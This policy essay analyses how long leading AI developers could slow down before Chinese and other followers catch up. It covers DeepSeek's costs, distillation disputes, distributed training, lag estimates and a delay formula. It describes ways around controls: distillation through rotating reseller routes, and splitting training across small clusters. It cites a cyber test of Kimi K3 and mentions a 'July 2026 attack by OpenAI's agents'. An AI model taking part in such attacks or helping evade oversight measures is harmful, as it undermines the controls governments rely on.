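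Developers can learn methods from one another. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI points out that rich developers can also learn from poor ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff. A follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

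The leaders' advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and bigger budgets have barely improved on that since. Followers catch up when they reach the same ceiling. Many everyday uses of language models may already be close to such a ceiling. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket, and said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Customers who choose cheaper models reduce the leaders' income even if no follower reaches the frontier. The leaders can still keep some of these customers by building their models into products people already use.

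Followers' models can also be dangerous even when the leader has a better one, for example if they can help somebody make a biological weapon. The leader may be able to use its better model for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use weaker models to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

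Some specialised models never needed a frontier budget. DeepMind's first AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used.

Heim and Pilz describe a critical period between the leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to many others. They want leading developers to test for such abilities early and warn governments, so that defences are ready before the period ends. A small group of leaders can do this well, but they can't stop the period from ending. The faster costs fall, the less time their coordination provides to prepare.

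### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became the best-known case of a cheap follower. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, the next month. Many people concluded that a few million dollars could now buy a place near the frontier. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours that the chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

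| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Further training to make it useful | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The sum leaves out earlier experiments, the researchers' pay and the later work that turned V3 into R1. It is also based on renting the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost about $100 million to buy, 18 times the quoted figure.

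The number is believable as the price of one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size takes 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap partly because of its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time, took 11 times as many chip-hours to train and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

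Later debate has been about where DeepSeek's training data came from. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers. Just Security takes this as a sign that engineering alone doesn't explain China's efficiency. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

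The agencies' evidence only partly applies to the original V3, the version whose cost is widely quoted. They list the American models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Those two came out in July and August 2025, more than six months after the original V3, so they can only have helped with later versions. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time. DeepSeek may well have saved money by learning from them, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

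DeepSeek's example shows that the final training run for a model near the frontier had become cheap by the end of 2024, with the cost falling roughly as fast as earlier trends would suggest. It doesn't show that a newcomer with $6 million could have done the same. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but American bans on chip exports.

### The dispute over distillation

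The American complaints grew through 2026. In February the three leading American developers described campaigns to extract their models' abilities. According to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made its own accusation in April. By September the NSA, CISA and the FBI had named six companies, Anthropic's three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge.

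According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. When one route closed, their software switched to another. They also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies call distillation the critical core of these companies' strategy and say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They advise American companies to share intelligence about such campaigns and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect one.

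US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that the United States wanted a monopoly (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the next export controls and sanctions are likely to aim more directly at models and algorithms. At private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment.

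Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers often distill their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build a competitor in their terms of use.

American developers disagree about how the law should treat distillation. Amodei wants a ban on industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets China build much better models than its chips would otherwise allow. In July, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX signed a letter defending open-weights models. They treated distillation as a standard technique and asked policymakers to target only direct misappropriation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI signed later, five months after its complaint about DeepSeek. The two positions are compatible, but developers could still disagree a lot about what counts as misappropriation. Commercial interests probably matter too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies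 can build models, and Anthropic sells access to the models that others copy.

Officials and developers also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The known savings fit the second view better. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and a several-fold saving from distillation would make up only part of that difference. Learning to reason also takes a lot of trial and error by the model itself, which a follower has to pay for.

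Developers can collect enough data to distill a model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Amodei, Bessent and Epoch AI all think that distillation alone can't let a follower overtake the leader. This makes it less of a threat to a slowdown than it seems. If the leaders paused, followers could learn all they could from the released models, but they would then have to do their own research to overtake. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in April that abilities built through distillation may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The surest way to block it is to keep the best models private, but the leaders would then lose the sales that fund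 their compute.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers who train their own models still need many chips at once, and inspectors can find a large cluster. Detection would be harder if a developer split the work among many small clusters. Chips must constantly exchange updates to the model during training. They do this over very fast cables inside a data centre, but the internet is far slower, so distributed training methods let each site work alone for longer between updates.

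In 2024, Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, an early experiment in distributed training, on chips spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used for V3 and less than an eight-thousandth of that used for Grok 4. The gap may have changed in the two years since, but frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, and distributed runs have to grow faster than that to narrow the gap.

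Developers can cause trouble for an agreement without catching up to the frontier. If slow connections between sites didn't reduce training efficiency, 128 sites with 16 chips each could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in two months. A run like Grok 4's would keep 6,250 such sites busy for several months, which would be hard to organise and harder to hide. But if software progress cut the compute needed tenfold each year, after two years about 63 sites could reach the same capability in the same time.

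Barnett, who works at MIRI, treats distributed training as one of the main ways to evade a limit on training compute. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or by inspecting smaller clusters. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic from distributed training, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit even if nobody trained across several sites. Suppose governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute can do today. If software progress were ten times a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. The American rule of November 2026 lets a data centre offer Chinese companies 750 H100s without a licence, and those chips could train the model in about six weeks. If progress were only three times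 a year, the training would take them nearly a year and a half. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, and he suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Such monitoring would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves.

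## How long leaders can hold back before others catch up

Once an outsider catches up with developers who have agreed to slow down, those developers must speed up again, bring the outsider into the agreement or let it pass them. How long they have before then depends partly on the lag, which is the time between the leaders reaching a capability and a given follower reaching it. It also depends on how fast the follower keeps moving after the leaders slow down.

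### How far behind the followers are

By recent estimates, the best Chinese and open-weights models are four to ten months behind the best American ones. The two groups largely overlap, because most of the strongest open models come from China. Epoch AI has measured both, and its *Open-weight models* adds results for particular skills. The other estimates below come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*; and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

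| Source | Followers | Lag | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Epoch AI | Open-weights models, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests only |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
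| British institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Comparison with earlier closed models |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weights models | 4 to 6 months, or 8 to 10 | Public benchmarks, or private ones |

A follower's lag is usually measured as the time between its release and that of the first leading model that scored at least as high. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the best closed model by then scored 60, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. The lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. For example, Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points on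 its index. A follower improving at 14 points a year, the trend for the whole frontier, would take about seven months to gain eight points.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks or accidentally train on the answers, and the lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks. DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro roughly level with two American models of early 2026, while CAISI, which included two tests that developers could not have trained on, found it closer to GPT-5, which is eight months older. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap. The British institute put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and thought it had since narrowed. The estimates agree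 more on the rough size of the lag than on whether it is growing or shrinking.

How close a model appears to the frontier depends on the test. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had all but erased the American lead, citing a ranking for one kind of programming. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the British and American governments published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3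 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Still, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which shows that a model months behind the frontier could already break into a small, badly defended network once someone had given it a way in.

Reports of near parity often use percentages. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. Even small percentage gaps can represent months of progress. On the November 2024 leaderboard described earlier, the original GPT-4 was only 11 per cent below the leading model, which came out 20 months later. If the same ratio applies to the newer scores, a gap of 2.7 per cent corresponds to about five months, which is well within the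 range of the other estimates.

The lag may have grown since the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, projects that it will reach up to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American developers get better at blocking distillation. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although changes to the index account for a little of that difference. These comparisons use released models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best model private.

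### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, counted in months of progress at their normal speed. They slow to a fraction s of that speed, while outsiders advance at v times it. The gap then shrinks by v − s months of progress every month, and outsiders draw level after

T = L/(v − s)

During that time the leaders make only sT months of normal progress. The rest is the delay they have gained:

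T − sT = (1 − s)L/(v − s)

With a lead of eight months, the formulas give these results:

| Leaders' speed (s) | Outsiders' speed (v) | Months until outsiders draw level | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a halt) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 27 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 80 | 40 |

If outsiders keep moving at the normal speed, the delay equals L whatever the leaders do. The leaders can use up their eight-month lead by stopping for eight months or by working at half speed for 16. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's view that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. A lead of four months would halve every figure in the last two columns.

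The outsiders' speed matters more than the size of the lead. Leaders who have an eight-month lead and slow to half speed gain 13 months if outsiders move at 0.8 times the leaders' full speed, and 40 months if outsiders move at 0.6 times that speed. If outsiders move no faster than the slowed leaders, they never catch up. Outsiders could also move faster than the leaders' full speed, for example if Chinese chip production grew quickly or a follower got access to much better AI researchers.

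### Why outsiders would slow down too

Followers make some of their progress by distilling the leaders' models and adopting their methods. When the leaders slow down, there is less new work to copy. Suppose a share d of the outsiders' normal progress depends on the leaders' new work and falls in proportion as the leaders slow. The outsiders' speed becomes

v = (1 − d) + ds

Then v − s equals (1 − d)(1 − s), and the delay simplifies to L/(1 − d). If d is 0.4 and the lead is eight months, leaders who go at half speed slow outsiders to 0.8 and gain a delay of 13 months, as in the table. Leaders who stop completely slow outsiders to 0.6 and gain the same delay, but use up their lead in half the time. A gentler slowdown therefore leaves more time to negotiate with the outsiders without shortening the delay.

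AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Put into the formula, these figures imply that between a third and two thirds of China's progress depends on American work. These shares are inferred from a judgement, and nobody has measured them directly. mtslive's *America First* suggests tracking how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If that share were high, coordination among American companies might achieve almost as much as a global agreement, and much sooner.

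Followers wouldn't slow down as soon as the leaders did. For some months they could keep learning from published methods and models already on sale, so v would start close to 1 and then fall. American companies could make it fall faster by keeping new models private. But mtslive also notes that slower public releases needn't mean much slower progress inside a company, in which case outsiders would fall behind even though the leaders were no more cautious than before.

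Theft could remove the lead. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain very advanced models soon after an American company trained them. Slowing down while improving security could then leave the United States with a longer lead than racing would. This depends on companies using the time for security, which an agreement could require.

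### The capable outsiders and what they lack

China has the most developers within reach of the frontier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese company fails or runs out of chips, another can take its place, so an agreement with a few of them would achieve little unless Beijing bound the others.

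Chips are the main weakness of Chinese AI companies. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, has less than a fifteenth of the computing speed of Nvidia's Rubin on low-precision work, and half the memory. In January 2026 executives of Chinese AI companies said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than theirs, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought that China could catch up in that time but needed better chipmaking machines. Both were presumably assuming that the American companies would not slow down.

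In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's supposed advantages in electricity, staff and data are weaker than Americans fear. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and pay at Chinese developers is around an eighth of the American level. Chinese companies still have to buy the specialised data needed for the later stages of training, which may account for more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined training compute by the end of 2026.

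Revenue is scarce too. CAISI (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is less than Anthropic earned on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Investors are making up some of the difference, having raised Z.ai's market value from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months.

Capable outsiders also have to want to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that an American rush to get there first could provoke China to race. If they are right, how fast China moves depends partly on what it thinks the United States is doing, so an American slowdown could lower v for political as well as technical reasons.

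Other governments fund their own developers. The Emirati-backed Institute of Foundation Models has a rich sponsor but no domestic source of advanced chips, so it depends on suppliers whose sales the US government can restrict.

Middle-sized countries could also pool their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Oxford, proposes a joint developer for what it calls bridge powers, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so sharing that cost makes sense for countries that can't afford it alone. The plan also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China.

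The partnership would start with very little compute. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in the clusters that Abecassis and colleagues counted, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Their combined total was less than the 100,000 in the earlier Grok 4 example. Europe plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and has committed over €20 billion to computing facilities. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, and they accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up. Member governments would also have to agree on where to build, whom to hire and who may use the results, which a single company can decide quickly.

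Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper option of relying on open models, partly because governments may stop companies from publishing models that threaten national security. The case for a rival developer gets stronger as the leaders withhold more of their models. If the plan succeeded, any agreement to slow frontier development would have to include one more party, though a developer controlled by several governments might be more willing to sign than a company with shareholders.

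### Whether to slow down now or later

Leaders can use up their lead only once, so they also have to choose when to hold back. OpenAI made an influential argument against delaying AI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It suggested that reaching AGI sooner might make coordination easier, and would leave less unused compute that AI could use to improve suddenly.

Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs for two years while developers keep buying chips. If the compute available for a run grows fivefold a year, a developer that breaks the cap at the end can train with 25 times as much compute as before. The danger is that it would make this jump in one run, without intermediate models from which to learn what goes wrong. AI Futures Project calls such a stockpile of unused compute "dry tinder". Using the chips to serve customers in the meantime doesn't remove the danger, because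 their owner can switch them back to training.

The history since 2023 supports part of OpenAI's argument. Fewer developers were near the frontier in 2023, so an agreement would have needed fewer parties. But nothing like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents had happened yet to persuade the leaders to sign one.

The point about compute has a weakness, because the supply of chips depends partly on what AI developers do. Chipmakers build factories to meet developers' orders, and revenue from better models helps pay for those orders. Hurrying towards AGI may therefore leave the world with more chips at the critical moment. A cap on both training and chip purchases would leave fewer chips available for a sudden increase in training than a cap on training alone.

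People who favour a slowdown also disagree about its timing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Studying their risks then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. AI Futures Project argues similarly for saving the slowdown until even later, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety work. It warns that limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute would cause most of the delay early, when extra time is less valuable.

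Waiting has risks of its own. AI Futures Project lists several:

- The government may change its mind before the planned moment.
- People may not agree that the moment has come until developers have passed it.
- Auditors and companies that have never practised a slowdown may manage it badly.

A leader that saves its lead for later can also lose it, for instance if export controls lapse. All of the project's members would slow down sharply once companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI ones, a point the members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they all support a moderate trial slowdown. A trial uses up little of the lead and would show how well the monitoring works, so it is easier to justify than a long early slowdown or no slowdown at all.

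### Bringing the outsiders in

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the capable developers. AI Futures Project estimates that it could let them hold back for years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. But a joint agreement would need stronger checks, since a government can hide chips or tamper with monitoring devices more easily than a company can. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips. Unused compute would also build up the longer the agreement lasted. To deal with this, the project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as the name suggests, would put both sides' chips at risk if the agreement collapsed.

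The United States and China have so far agreed only to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI to begin in November, which Trump and Xi approved at their Washington summit in September 2026. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's Foreign Ministry described the dialogue as covering both the risks and the benefits of AI, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Xi had already rejected Amodei's plan for a slowdown.

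On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development itself, but neither government has adopted that aim.

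Export controls lengthen the lead and probably lower v, and they don't require the outsiders' consent. In the model, increasing the lead from eight months to 12 makes the delay 50% longer. Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety talks with China while keeping the controls, and he opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic argues that defending the American advantage in compute would also make successful safety talks with China more likely.

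Qian doubts that a longer lead would ever lead to a slowdown. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies suggested that more was always better. Trump's position in September fits her account. He cited a US lead of at least a year, longer than the estimates of the current lag, as a reason not to slow down. Controls can give the leader time for a slowdown, but somebody still has to decide to use it that way, and the controls also make China less willing to trust the country proposing the slowdown.

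Rules on chip supply could reach outsiders that neither of these approaches covers. A joint European developer or a Gulf state would need chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else, and suppliers could sell only to buyers who accept inspections. To slow frontier development, such a rule would have to apply to American buyers too, but the US government currently uses its power over suppliers mainly against China. The rule would also miss chips outside any monitoring, which AI Futures Project calls dark compute. These would include China's own chips unless China joined.
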